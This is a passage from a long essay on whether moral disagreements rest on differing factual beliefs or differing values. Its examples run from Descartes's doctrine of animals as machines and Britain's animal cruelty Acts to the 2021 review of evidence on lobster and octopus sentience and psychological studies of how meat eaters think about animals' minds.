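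Doris and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a fact that would bring the two sides together, since northerners and southerners would agree that the man had been insulted. But at least one other fact could matter, which is how a man's neighbours would judge him for letting the insult pass. Nisbett and Cohen found that southerners were more likely to say that someone who did so was "not much of a man". A southerner who expects his neighbours to think this of him and a northerner who expects nobody to care may both be right. Some of the difference in how they act could then come from living among different people, as with Duncker's moneylenders. This cannot explain all of the difference, because the neighbours must have some reason of their own for despising him.

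Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser raised another doubt in 2010. In the surveys, 80% of southerners and 65% of northerners strongly agreed that a man has the right to kill to defend his family, and 19% of southerners and 13% of northerners thought violence was extremely justified in response to various insults. If most of the others agreed less strongly, the two groups made the same judgements with different emphasis. Caven replies that this could still be a difference in values, because people can recognise the same values and give them different weight. That seems right, and differences in weight may be the usual case. The elders too may have thought a bird's pain was bad, but not bad enough to stop a child's game.

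Fraser and Hauser prefer a study of rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, who did not judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen. Mayans in a nearby city and Western internet users did judge it worse. Because the harm is the same in both cases, this difference is harder to explain by different beliefs about consequences. Philosophers still disagree about how much such results prove. According to the encyclopedia's article on moral disagreement, confident estimates are premature, partly because nobody has settled which influences on a moral judgement, such as emotion, count as distortions.

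### A bell curve of opinions

In 2018 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, responded to another blogger who had written that conservatives had such different values that about half the country was evil. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, published on Slate Star Codex, he argued that people reach such conclusions far too quickly.

Alexander begins with disputes over foreign aid that go beyond whether it works. Some people say that a country should look after only its own citizens, while others say that foreigners matter just as much. Their behavior does not fit a plain conflict of values. Hardly anyone in the second group wants to move the budget of Medicaid, which pays for the health care of poor Americans, to clinics in Africa, where each dollar would do more good. People in the first group give money after foreign disasters. Alexander thinks that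 nearly everyone has both impulses, but treats one as a principle and dismisses the other as noise. Opinions lie along a bell curve, with a few consistent people at each end. They also change with politics. He points out that many liberals who now find opposition to immigration incomprehensible opposed immigration themselves ten years earlier.

He is persuasive about how much people exaggerate differences in values, but those differences can still be important, since a continuous scale can have ends that are far apart. He also treats too much as fact when he explains the September 11 hijackers, with whom he says he may have had no value differences at all. He imagines believing that Wahhabi Islam is literally true, that a sinful West is destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide revolt. But "sinful" is already a value judgement, and even if they believed the rest,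 most people would refuse to kill thousands of office workers to start a revolt. He needs a further belief, that rules against violence don't work, and he himself calls that only "sort of" factual.

Alexander accepts that a few differences in values are real. He and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political and social question, and neither was religious. She thought creating additional happy people was obviously good, and he thought it obviously wasn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came to understand each other better without getting any closer to agreement. He also says he would let half of all species die out in exchange for something useful, if those species were all obscure snails or sponges. This horrifies some environmentalists who agree with him on every issue that people vote on.

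The couple are in one way a better example than Brandt's elders, because they spoke the same language, had similar backgrounds and had years to discover any belief that only one of them held. But we have only one side's recollection. A researcher could ask both parties, before they give their verdicts, to write down everything they expect to follow from the act and how sure they are of it. Where their expectations differ, he could ask each of them to suppose that the other's are right. If they still disagree after taking time to think and hearing each other's reasons, anyone who says that a hidden belief is responsible should have to name it.

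An investigator should also try cases where only the suspected value is at stake. Brandt could have asked the elders to imagine a toy bird that the children would enjoy exactly as much as a live one. If the elders had seen no reason to prefer the toy, they would have given no weight to a bird's pain. If they had preferred it because it could not suffer, they would have shared Brandt's concern about the pain, though probably less strongly.

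## Laws against cruelty to animals: did beliefs or values change?

Brandt looked among the Hopi for a belief that birds feel nothing, and did not find it. In seventeenth-century Europe, some philosophers held that belief about every animal. But hardly anyone in Britain had ever doubted that a beaten cow was in pain, so a discovery that animals suffer is a poor explanation of why Britain was fining people who beat cattle by 1822. It is a fair explanation of why Britain recognised lobsters as sentient, which means able to have feelings, in 2022.

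### Animals as machines

The French philosopher René Descartes argued in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that animals are machines made by God. He thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that people could recognize a machine in the shape of a man, because it could not reply sensibly to whatever they said to it and would fail at any task its parts did not fit. Animals fail in both ways and even the dullest people do not, so Descartes concluded that people have a rational soul and animals have none.

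This argument concerns thought and language, not pain. Hatfield, in *Animals*, explains how the two are connected. In Descartes's system only a mind, which is an immaterial substance, can feel, so a creature without a mind cannot feel. Cottingham, in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, doubts that Descartes went that far. He separates seven claims, running from "animals are machines" to "animals are totally without feeling", and argues that Descartes could hold the first without the last, since an automaton was just a thing that moves itself. Harrison, in *Descartes on Animals* (1992), adds that Leibniz called the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton, and he can't have meant that people feel nothing.

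Descartes's letters give some support to both readings. In 1648 the English philosopher Henry More wrote to him that the doctrine was murderous. Descartes replied in February 1649 that he did not deny animals sensation so far as it depends on a bodily organ (translated in Cohen's *Descartes and Henry More on the beast-machine*, 1936). He had earlier distinguished the stimulation of the organs, which animals share with us, from pain, which he placed in the mind, so he may not have been conceding that animals feel pain. He also told More that nobody can prove that animals do not think. The Italian study *Sensibilità e automatismo negli animali-macchina* credits the philosopher Margaret Dauler Wilson with tracing this retreat, from claiming proof in 1637 to claiming only probability in 1649. Hatfield's reading seems to fit the system better, and Descartes's followers certainly took him to deny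 that animals feel.

In the same letter, Descartes remarked that his opinion was not so much cruel to animals as kind to people, since it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they ate or killed animals. Few people in 1649 felt guilty about eating meat, however, so they had little need of an excuse. That is a reason to doubt that his opinion was a motivated belief, though his remark makes it look like one. A motivated belief is a factual belief that people hold partly because it helps justify something they want to do, and psychologists have since looked for such beliefs in meat eaters.

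His follower Malebranche wrote more bluntly that animals eat without pleasure and cry without pain. One of his arguments was that pain is a punishment for sin, animals have never sinned, and a just God would not punish the innocent, so animals feel no pain. In *God's creatures*, Strickland finds six arguments of this type among Malebranche, Antoine Dilly and their allies, based on God's justice, providence, economy, glory and wisdom. Malebranche's factual belief therefore rested partly on a view about what is fair, and nobody could have weakened it by pointing to an animal that seemed to be in pain.

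The evidence that the doctrine led anyone to cut up living animals is thin. The most quoted witness is Nicolas Fontaine, a former secretary at Port-Royal, a religious community near Paris. He recalled that men there beat dogs with indifference, laughed at anyone who pitied them and said the cries were only the noise of a spring in a clock. He also recalled that they nailed dogs to boards by the paws to watch the blood circulate. But Fontaine wrote as an old man, decades after the events, and his memoirs were published only in the 1730s, after his death. Another story, in which Malebranche kicks a pregnant dog and explains to a shocked visitor that it feels nothing, was first printed more than forty years after Malebranche died.

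Descartes himself cut open living animals. He cut the tip off a live dog's heart and put his finger inside to feel it beat. But he was arguing with William Harvey, who did not share the doctrine and had worked out the circulation of the blood partly by opening live animals. The physician Galen had done much the same in ancient Rome. In 1664 the English scientist Robert Hooke kept a dog alive with its chest open by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. He wrote afterwards that he would hardly repeat the experiment because of the torture to the animal, but he did a similar one three years later. So people who believed that animals feel pain did the same kind of experiments as Descartes. If Fontaine's story is true, the doctrine may have spared some experimenters Hooke's discomfort, but they had other reasons for wanting to see the blood circulate.

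### Burning cats

People who burned cats for fun seem to have known that it hurt the animals. In several parts of Europe, crowds hoisted cats over a bonfire, often at midsummer, and watched them die. The historian Norman Davies describes the custom at a fair in sixteenth-century Paris, where spectators laughed as the cats howled. Many details come from later retellings and are uncertain, but a Benedictine monk wrote a dissertation on the cat burnings in Metz as late as 1758.

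People associated cats with witchcraft and sometimes burned them as symbols of the Devil, which gave an excuse to anyone who wanted one. If cats really had been the Devil's agents, killing them might have been a sort of self-defence, but that would not explain why people laughed.

If someone had convinced the crowd that cats were clockwork, the show would probably have lost much of its appeal, because they found the cats' pain funny. So by the correction test, their pleasure probably did rest on a belief about cats, but the belief was true. Most of us would say that the fault was in what they enjoyed. A milder reading is that many of them laughed without thinking about what the cats felt, as people do when a man slips on ice. In that case, someone who wanted to change them would only have needed to make them think about what they already knew.

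William Hogarth seems to have been trying to do this in 1751 with *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a set of cheap prints. The first shows boys tormenting dogs and cats in a London street while another boy begs them to stop. Hogarth expected anyone who looked at the picture to see, without argument, that the animals could feel.

### Bentham and the Acts of 1822 and 1835

If Britain passed its cruelty laws because people had learned something about animals, we should find opponents who doubted that cattle feel pain and reformers who produced evidence that they do. The laws should have followed soon after the evidence and covered the animals it was about. If people had instead come to care more about pain that nobody disputed, the two sides should have argued over whether that pain mattered, using arguments that were already old. The laws should have covered whichever animals people had come to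 care about.

In a famous footnote published in 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but "can they suffer?", as Fuller quotes him in *Advancing the legal rights of animals, as sentient beings*. He took it for granted that they can, and wanted his readers to agree that this was enough to make animals matter morally. He added that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, but said it would make no difference if it were not. He relied on another claim about their minds only when he defended eating them, arguing that animals do not spend their lives dreading death. If pigs turned out to dread slaughter for months, part of that defence would fail.

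The principle was older than Bentham. The clergyman Humphrey Primatt had written in 1776 that "pain is pain", whether a man or a beast feels it. Colonists in Massachusetts had forbidden cruelty to domestic animals in 1641, only four years after Descartes's *Discourse*. The UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (Defra, 2025) nevertheless calls Britain's Act of 1822 the world's first known animal welfare law.

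Parliament rejected bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802. In 1809 Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, proposed a general law against wanton cruelty. He reminded the Lords, without trying to prove it, that animals see, hear and feel pain and pleasure much as we do, and he argued that God had given people power over animals as a trust. William Windham, who led the opposition in the Commons, complained that magistrates would punish the poor while gentlemen went on hunting. He did not reply that animals feel little. In 1821 Richard Martin, the member for Galway, brought in a bill to protect horses. When someone proposed adding donkeys, the House laughed, though not from any belief that donkeys could not feel. The reporter for *The Times* could hardly hear over the laughter, and somebody shouted that cats would be next.

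Martin succeeded in 1822. His Act let magistrates impose fines of ten shillings to five pounds on anyone who wantonly and cruelly beat or ill-treated a horse, cow, sheep or other "cattle". It left out dogs and cats, and the courts soon decided that it left out bulls too. Nobody could have derived that list from a theory about which animals feel pain. Although nothing new had been discovered about bulls since 1822, Joseph Pease, a Quaker, persuaded Parliament in 1835 to add bulls, dogs and other domestic animals, and to ban baiting and cockfighting pits.

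The dates and the arguments both suggest that people's concern for animals changed, though beliefs may have changed earlier and helped prepare for that change. In 1764 Voltaire used dissection to argue against the followers of Descartes. He wrote that they nail a dog to a table, find in it the same organs of feeling they have themselves, and still say it feels nothing. This was a good factual argument, but he aimed it at philosophers. The carters and bull-baiters whom Martin and Pease wanted to restrain had probably never heard of the doctrine that animals feel nothing.

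Historians have also suggested less flattering motives, and public order was certainly one of them. Parliament wrote into the 1835 Act that animal fights were a nuisance to the neighbourhood and corrupted those who went to them. Reformers also said that people who torment animals go on to hurt people. In Hogarth's prints, the boy who tortures a dog grows up to be a murderer. The reformers' claim is a factual belief, though about people rather than animals, and a reformer who relied on it alone should have given up the cause if it proved false. But Thomas Aquinas had made the same argument in the thirteenth century, so it can't explain why Parliament acted in 1822.

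Class explains more, since Parliament banned bull-baiting, which poor men enjoyed, but left the gentry their fox hunting. The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith said in 1809 that reformers were suppressing the vices of people with less than £500 a year. Hunting foxes with hounds stayed legal in England until 2005, and Defra was still promising in December 2025 to ban trail hunting, in which hounds follow a scent laid in advance. Yet snobbery about bull-baiters does not show that the reformers were indifferent to bulls. A man can sincerely care about bulls and still fail to see the cruelty of fox hunting because he hunts foxes himself.

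The historian Keith Thomas connected the new feeling for animals with the growth of towns, where more and more people could live without handling working animals. But the number of working horses in Britain grew during the nineteenth century, and reformers saw carters flogging them on the streets of London. Thomas's explanation is more plausible if it is about who handled the animals, since the people who signed petitions seldom drove the carts.

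None of these explanations depends on people learning that animals suffer, but they do make it harder to establish that values changed. Suppose a shopkeeper has always disliked bull-baiting but kept quiet because his customers enjoyed it. After moving to a street where nobody baits bulls, he signs a petition against it. His beliefs and values haven't changed, but acting on them has become easier. Someone reading the debates in Parliament couldn't distinguish him from a man who had come to care more about animals.

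### The evidence on crabs, lobsters and octopuses

People who agreed that nobody should torture a cow could still disagree about whether a lobster feels anything. In May 2021 the British government introduced a bill to recognise vertebrates as sentient. Defra had a team at the London School of Economics examine whether two groups of invertebrates were sentient too, the cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and the decapod crustaceans (including crabs, lobsters and prawns).

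Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. They separate pain from nociception, in which nerves detect something harmful and the animal may feel nothing. A person who touches a hot stove begins to pull the hand away before the pain arrives, so an animal that pulls away has not shown that it hurts. Comparing brains does not help much either, because our ancestors and theirs parted more than 500 million years ago. The team therefore looked for eight signs, none of them conclusive alone:

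1. receptors that detect harmful stimuli;
2. brain regions that combine information from different senses;
3. nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions;
4. responses to harm that change with painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own equivalent chemicals;
5. trade-offs between avoiding harm and getting a reward;
6. flexible protection of an injured part, such as tending a wound;
7. learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it;
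8. seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found an example of the fifth in hermit crabs. When they gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, the crabs were less likely to leave a shell of a kind they preferred, which a simple reflex would not explain. Robyn Crook found an example of the eighth in octopuses. Those she had injected with acetic acid later favoured a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not.

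Birch and colleagues then counted the signs for each animal, including a sign only if they had high or very high confidence that the animal shows it. They rated the evidence of sentience "very strong" if an animal had seven or more signs, "strong" if it had five or six, and "substantial" if it had three or four.

| Animals | Signs shown with high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
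| Octopuses | 7 | very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | below the scale |
| Penaeid prawns | 1 | below the scale |
| Nautiluses | 1 | below the scale |

A low number mostly means that few people have studied the animal. The team was not confident that any of these groups lacks any of the signs. They recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods, including the prawns, because the law already protects every vertebrate based on research on a few species such as rats.

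On 19 November 2021 the government widened the bill to include them, and it became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. This looks much more like a change of belief than the Act of 1822 does, because ministers asked scientists to investigate a question of fact and changed the law based on the answer.

They also needed a view about what to do when the answer is uncertain. Birch and colleagues say that nobody can settle beyond reasonable doubt whether these animals are sentient, although TRT World's *Lobsters, octopi, crabs recognised as ‘sentient beings’ by UK bill* reported that the review had proven it. They also say that a serious risk to an animal's welfare can justify acting on weaker evidence. The biologist T. H. Huxley made a similar argument in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He conceded that nobody could refute Descartes outright, but thought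 it was better to err on the side of domestic animals, given what a mistake would mean for them. Someone who agrees with the review on every point of evidence could still reject this precautionary advice.

Amending the bill also required little change in practice. The government promised in its announcement, *Lobsters, octopus and crabs recognised as sentient beings*, that the amendment would have no direct effect on shellfish catching or restaurant kitchens. The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have given proper regard to animals' welfare when making policy, which Fuller calls practically modest.

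Other laws do not follow the evidence closely, and in November 2026 a group of 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers to complain. Veit (2026) reproduces their letter in *Breaking News*. The law on scientific experiments protects cephalopods but not decapods, so it covers the barely studied nautilus and leaves out true crabs, for which the evidence is strong. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, covers neither group.

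### Boiling them alive

Cooks commonly kill lobsters by dropping them into boiling water. Birch and colleagues advised banning this wherever a more humane method is available, unless the cook stuns the animal effectively first. They preferred splitting a lobster lengthwise or spiking a crab in two places.

Britain could follow this advice using a principle already in its law. Rules on killing animals, in force since 2014 in Wales and 2015 in England, forbid anyone to cause avoidable pain to animals, including decapods. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes how a charity, the Animal Law Foundation, applied these rules to lobsters in a letter to the Welsh government. Boiling a lobster to death can take several minutes, while splitting it takes at most ten seconds. If lobsters feel pain, boiling them therefore causes avoidable pain and is already illegal.

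The public seems to accept the principle. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which almost 80% said it was unacceptable to boil these animals alive if they experience pain. The "if" makes this a question about values, because respondents don't have to decide whether the animals feel pain. People who never cook lobster can also give this answer easily.

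In December 2025 Defra promised guidance saying that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill a decapod. Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) reported this as a coming ban, but Defra had promised only to explain the existing rules. In its *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB) accepted that the rules seem to apply and pointed out that nobody had told the trade what they mean in practice. At the end of March 2026 the minister Angela Eagle was still promising the guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026). The Welsh government has since told the Animal Law Foundation that boiling animals alive is not acceptable, as Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*. Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, replied in *The Welsh Government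 says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that Welsh kitchens were still doing it. In November 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the British governments, had not yet started its review of how the trade treats decapods.

Some of this is ordinary delay, and many cooks may not have heard that scientists think lobsters feel pain, or may not believe it. But ministers have accepted that lobsters feel pain and still decline some of the review's advice. The review recommended a ban on selling live decapods to untrained people, who are likely to kill them badly. In December 2025 Eagle answered that the government had no plans for one (Parallel Parliament, *Shellfish*, 2025). The government may think such a ban would do little good, or it may be willing to protect lobsters only when doing so costs the trade very little.

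Insects are now in the position lobsters were in before 2021. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which nearly 600 academics have signed, finds "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are conscious and calls it "irresponsible" to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal. The first claim is about evidence, but the second is a value judgement that someone could reject while accepting the first. Farmers already raise insects for food and animal feed. Suppose two ministers read the same studies, both put the chance that a farmed cricket can suffer at one in ten, and agree on what humane killing would cost, but only one wants to require it. Teaching them more of the existing evidence about crickets would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much to spend on an animal that probably feels nothing.

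## Meat eaters and animal minds: when practice shapes belief

Most people dislike cruelty to animals but also eat them, a combination psychologists call the "meat paradox". They would find it easier to do both if pigs and cows thought and felt very little, so they have a reason to hope that this is true.

Caring about animals and eating them is not a paradox for everyone, since someone can object to animals' suffering without objecting to killing them for food, as Bentham did. The conflict is sharper over how farms treat animals while they are alive. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) cites American survey findings that 49% of people support a ban on factory farming and that 58% think most farmed animals are treated well. About 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. Someone who buys cheap pork and believes that pigs have decent lives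 may never have looked into it. But the belief is also convenient, and if he holds it partly for that reason, it is a motivated belief that his eating habits help to support.

### The cow and the lamb

Psychologists usually explain such beliefs by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and behaviour conflict. A meat eater could end the discomfort by giving up meat or by ceasing to care about animals, but it is easier to believe that the animals they eat have less of a mind. In 2012 the psychologist Brock Bastian and three colleagues ran an experiment with 66 students to test whether people do this. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated it with 959 American meat eaters in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024).

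Each participant first saw a picture of a cow or a lamb and read that it would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass. They rated from 1 to 7 how much it had each of 15 mental capacities, from hunger, pain and fear to planning, wishes and pride. Then they saw the other animal, read that it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat, and rated it the same way.

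The grazing animal scored 4.81 on average and the animal bound for slaughter 4.66. Researchers report such a difference as an effect size, *d*. Here *d* is the average drop divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the drop varied from one person to another:

*d* = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30

Bastian's team had found a *d* of 0.40. If the drops followed a normal curve, a *d* of 0.30 would mean that about 62% of people credited the animal bound for slaughter with less mind than the grazing one, and 38% credited it with more. The tendency is therefore reliable in a large group but predicts any one person's answer poorly. The drop is also small, equivalent to lowering two of the fifteen ratings by one point each. Both averages were above the midpoint of the scale. Because they combine ratings of pain with ratings of planning and pride, many participants may have remained sure that lambs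 feel pain and only doubted that lambs make plans.

Everyone rated the grazing animal first, so part of the drop could come from rating a second animal, whatever its fate. A larger sample would not fix this. The researchers also studied only meat eaters. If people rate the doomed animal's mind lower because they want to eat it, vegetarians should not do the same, and Jacobs and colleagues recommend testing this. There is some other evidence that the motive matters. In two studies with 606 people in total, Tan, Bastian and Smillie found in *Meating of the Minds* that those most committed to meat denied animals' minds most strongly when reminded that eating meat involves animal suffering. So did people who were worse at managing their emotions, who may have more need of a comforting belief.

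Jacobs and colleagues also asked about 32 kinds of animal, from gorillas to houseflies, with each person rating eight. The more mind people saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it. The correlation was −0.45, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This fits the idea that people play down the minds of animals they eat, but it would also appear if people avoided eating animals they thought were clever. When the researchers compared people instead of animals, the correlation shrank to −0.06. People who saw more mind in animals in general were barely less willing to eat them than people who saw less.

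### Pigs, tapirs and trablans

Piazza and Loughnan (2016) suggested in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* that meat eaters have another way to avoid the moral conflict. They can accept that an animal is clever but disregard this when they decide how people should treat it.

First they checked whether people think intelligence matters. They asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on a distant planet discover an animal called the trablan. Half the participants read that trablans use tools and learn simple rules to get food, and the other half read that trablans can do neither. One of the scientists suggests hunting and eating them to make the supplies last longer, although there is enough food. Of those who read about the clever trablans, 93.5% voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% of those who read about the stupid ones. The participants' own diets made little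 difference.

In the second study, 143 British people who ate pork each read about either pigs, trablans or tapirs. Tapirs are mammals that people eat in parts of Asia and South America. The text described the animal as either quite smart compared with dogs or inferior to them, and only the name changed from one animal to another. The participants then learned that people farm the animal for meat and treat it brutally. They answered five questions, such as how guilty they would feel about eating it and how wrong it is to eat it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for moral standing from 0 to 100.

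The third study, with 117 people, was only about pigs. Some participants answered for themselves, and others answered on behalf of "John", who owns a dog, loves bacon and has just come across the information about pigs.

| Judgement | Animal described as unintelligent | Animal described as intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view of trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Own view of tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
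| Own view of pigs (second study) | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Own view of pigs (third study) | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| John's expected view of pigs | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

Suppose a man says that a pig's intelligence has no bearing on whether he may eat it. He may sincerely believe this, in which case his values differ from those of people who think it matters. But then a tapir's intelligence should not matter to him either. If he would spare a tapir because it is intelligent, but not an equally intelligent pig, he seems to accept that intelligence matters and to ignore that principle when it would mean giving up pork. Asking him only about pigs would not distinguish him from someone who never accepted the principle. He has no wish to eat tapirs, so he can apply the principle to them without giving anything up.

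The design is better than the results. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence did not affect people's own judgements of pigs, but in both studies it raised the score by about nine points. With only about fifty people judging pigs for themselves in each study, they could not tell an effect of that size from chance. The second study also did not establish that intelligence mattered less for pigs than for tapirs and trablans. The effects for the three animals were 9, 16 and 23 points, but differences that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.32). The text also changed people's opinion of pigs less, probably because they already knew something about pigs. Readers of the two versions differed by 2.7 points on a seven-point scale in how intelligent they thought pigs were, compared with about 3.4 points for tapirs and trablans.

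The gap between participants' own views and those they expected John to have is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.018), and Piazza and Loughnan found it again in data from another 168 people. But it is less informative about values, because a participant could expect John to feel guilty and sincerely think that he had no reason to. An atheist can likewise predict that a priest will feel guilty about missing Mass without thinking that missing Mass is wrong. Still, participants knew little about John except that he liked dogs and bacon, so it is suspicious that they expected him to be so much more moved than they were.

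Another result in the table is harder to explain away. People who read that their animal was clever rated pigs, tapirs and trablans as equally intelligent, yet rated pigs about 25 points lower in moral standing. The obvious explanation is that people want to eat pigs. Another is that several of the questions were about guilt, and someone who has eaten bacon for thirty years may find it hard to feel very guilty about it, even if he is reasoning fairly.

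### Not wanting to know

Someone who never learns that pigs are clever doesn't have to deny or ignore it. In *Unpalatable truths*, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) found that among 311 British meat eaters, those more committed to eating meat were somewhat more likely to say they would rather not know about the sentience of animals raised for food (a correlation of 0.26). In two further studies with 429 people, the more committed were less interested in articles about intelligent pigs, but their commitment made no clear difference to their interest in articles about intelligent dogs or about the mental limitations of pigs.

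In the last two studies, 707 people browsed what they took to be a real website, either a scientific article or an online butcher's shop. Pop-ups interrupted them with facts about animals, for example that pigs can use objects as tools or that chickens feel pain. The more committed meat eaters closed the pop-ups about farm animals sooner, but not those about dogs, cats and horses. Each pop-up also linked to more information, but only 42 people clicked a link, too few to compare the more committed meat eaters with the rest.

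This kind of avoidance is a clue to what people value. Someone who didn't care whether pigs can think would have no reason to avoid only the articles that suggest they can. If he does, he probably suspects that those articles would give him a reason to stop eating pork, and he could hardly suspect that unless he thought a pig's mind mattered.

The relationships are weak, however, and do not show which came first. Perhaps people who have never found pigs interesting are more likely to become keen meat eaters. *Appetite for Ignorance* (2025) reports two studies of whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. The findings were mixed, though eating beef led people to avoid information about the environmental effects of cattle. Leach and colleagues warn against giving up on informing people, because even fairly committed meat eaters showed some interest in the information.

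### Pamphlets, films and meals

If people eat meat partly because they underestimate animals' minds or think farms treat animals better than they do, correcting those beliefs should change what they eat. In 2019, Haile and colleagues tested this at an American college by randomly giving 685 students one of two pamphlets. One, from the campaign group Vegan Outreach, described conditions on factory farms and asked readers to stop eating meat. The other was about cruel dog breeders and did not mention diet. The students paid for meals with their ID cards, so the researchers had records of about 200,000 meals and did not have to rely on what students said they ate, as many trials do.

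Overall, the pamphlet had no detectable effect. The students chose meat or fish for about 56% of their meals, and Haile and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 1.9 percentage points over the two years of data. During the first semester, men bought slightly less poultry and fish, and women bought slightly less beef. This pattern faded after two months. The researchers could not explain it and doubt that another trial would find it.

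They also asked students a month later what the pamphlet had taught them. Students who said it had taught them about the treatment of farm animals did not change what they ate, while those who said it had not taught them this cut their meat consumption by 3.6 points in the first month. If ignorance had kept the students eating meat, we would expect the opposite. But this result was one of 51 comparisons, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for that number.

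The pamphlet may have been too weak a test, since some students only skimmed it and others never read it. Haile and colleagues compare it with two classroom trials that also used records of real purchases. Students who heard a 50-minute lecture on climate change and health reduced their meat purchases by 6.1 percentage points that semester. Philosophy students who read about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it in class reduced theirs by 6.3 points for several weeks. Neither trial tested the effect of correcting beliefs about animals' minds alone, since the lecture was about other facts and the philosophy class discussed principles as well as facts.

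Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute documentary about how eating animal products harms health, the environment and animals. Twelve days later they questioned viewers in what looked like an unrelated survey, so that people would not just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Viewers reported eating under an ounce less of animal products a week than people who had watched a motivational speech, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not value animals more highly either.

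In a second experiment, the researchers asked people about their plans as soon as the video ended. Those who had seen the documentary were 3.4 times as likely as the others to say they would eat less meat. In a third, they recruited people interested in nutrition research and added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email. The documentary still did not change what people said they ate. Mathur and colleagues conclude that a large change in intentions need not lead to any change in diet.

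Thomas-Walters et al. (2025) had more success with a single choice. They showed 4,871 Americans presentations built at random from 14 modules on subjects such as animal suffering, the environment and health. They then asked how much each person valued a meat product and a plant-based one, with real stakes to encourage honest answers. The average presentation raised the value of the plant-based product by $10.05 relative to the meat. The effect ranged from about $4.40 (44% of the average) for the weakest modules on the most resistant people to about $20.50 (204%) for the strongest modules on the most persuadable.

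Effects on what people eat later are much smaller. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, this time measured against how much consumption varies between people. It was 0.09 for appeals to the environment, 0.08 for health and 0.03 for animal welfare. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish successes, the overall effect fell to 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. When Green's team added 22 studies that fell just short of their standards, the average rose to 0.20. The effects were particularly large in studies that measured the outcome immediately or used small samples.

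Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the analysis for mishandling missing data, leaving out small studies and guessing many effect sizes. For example, where a paper reported no effect but gave too little detail to calculate its size, Green and colleagues entered 0.01. These criticisms make the exact averages doubtful, but not the results of the pamphlet and documentary trials, which on their own found almost no effect.

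### Why information changes so little

Perhaps most of these trials never corrected a false belief. The meat eaters who rated the cow and the lamb already thought that both had minds, and many people know that factory farms are unpleasant. But Piazza and Loughnan did change people's beliefs about how intelligent pigs are, and this had much less effect on their views about eating pigs.

Another possibility is that the belief never supported the practice. If eating pigs leads a man to think they are stupid, evidence that they are clever removes an excuse but doesn't change his appetite. He can find plenty of other excuses. Leach and colleagues note that people more committed to eating meat are also more inclined to call it natural, normal, necessary and nice.

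Alternatively, the belief may affect what people eat, but less than taste and habit do. Even the students in the pamphlet trial who called themselves vegetarians bought meat or fish for about 17.5% of their meals. Some of those meals may have been for friends, but these students surely knew already that meat comes from animals. Price and inconvenience explain little here, because every food station had a vegetarian dish and it usually cost the same as the meat. They may explain more in an ordinary supermarket.

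Habit seems to explain more than the other two, at least for people who say they want to eat less meat. Facts about meat do seem to have some influence, since Thomas-Walters et al. shifted the relative value of two products by $10. But a person can pay more for one plant-based product without changing how he eats for the rest of the year. Habit also fits Green and colleagues' finding that trials aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25, since someone who gives up beef can still eat chicken. These results do not show whether the same is true of beliefs about animals' minds, because the presentations also covered health and the environment, and trials about red meat often give people health reasons to eat less of it.

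Changing a habit permanently is harder. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, a trial with French university students, those who pledged to eat less meat cut down more during the month than a waiting-list group. Three months later, both groups had cut down by the same amount. The waiting-list group had also volunteered, so wanting to eat less meat may have mattered more in the long run than the pledge.

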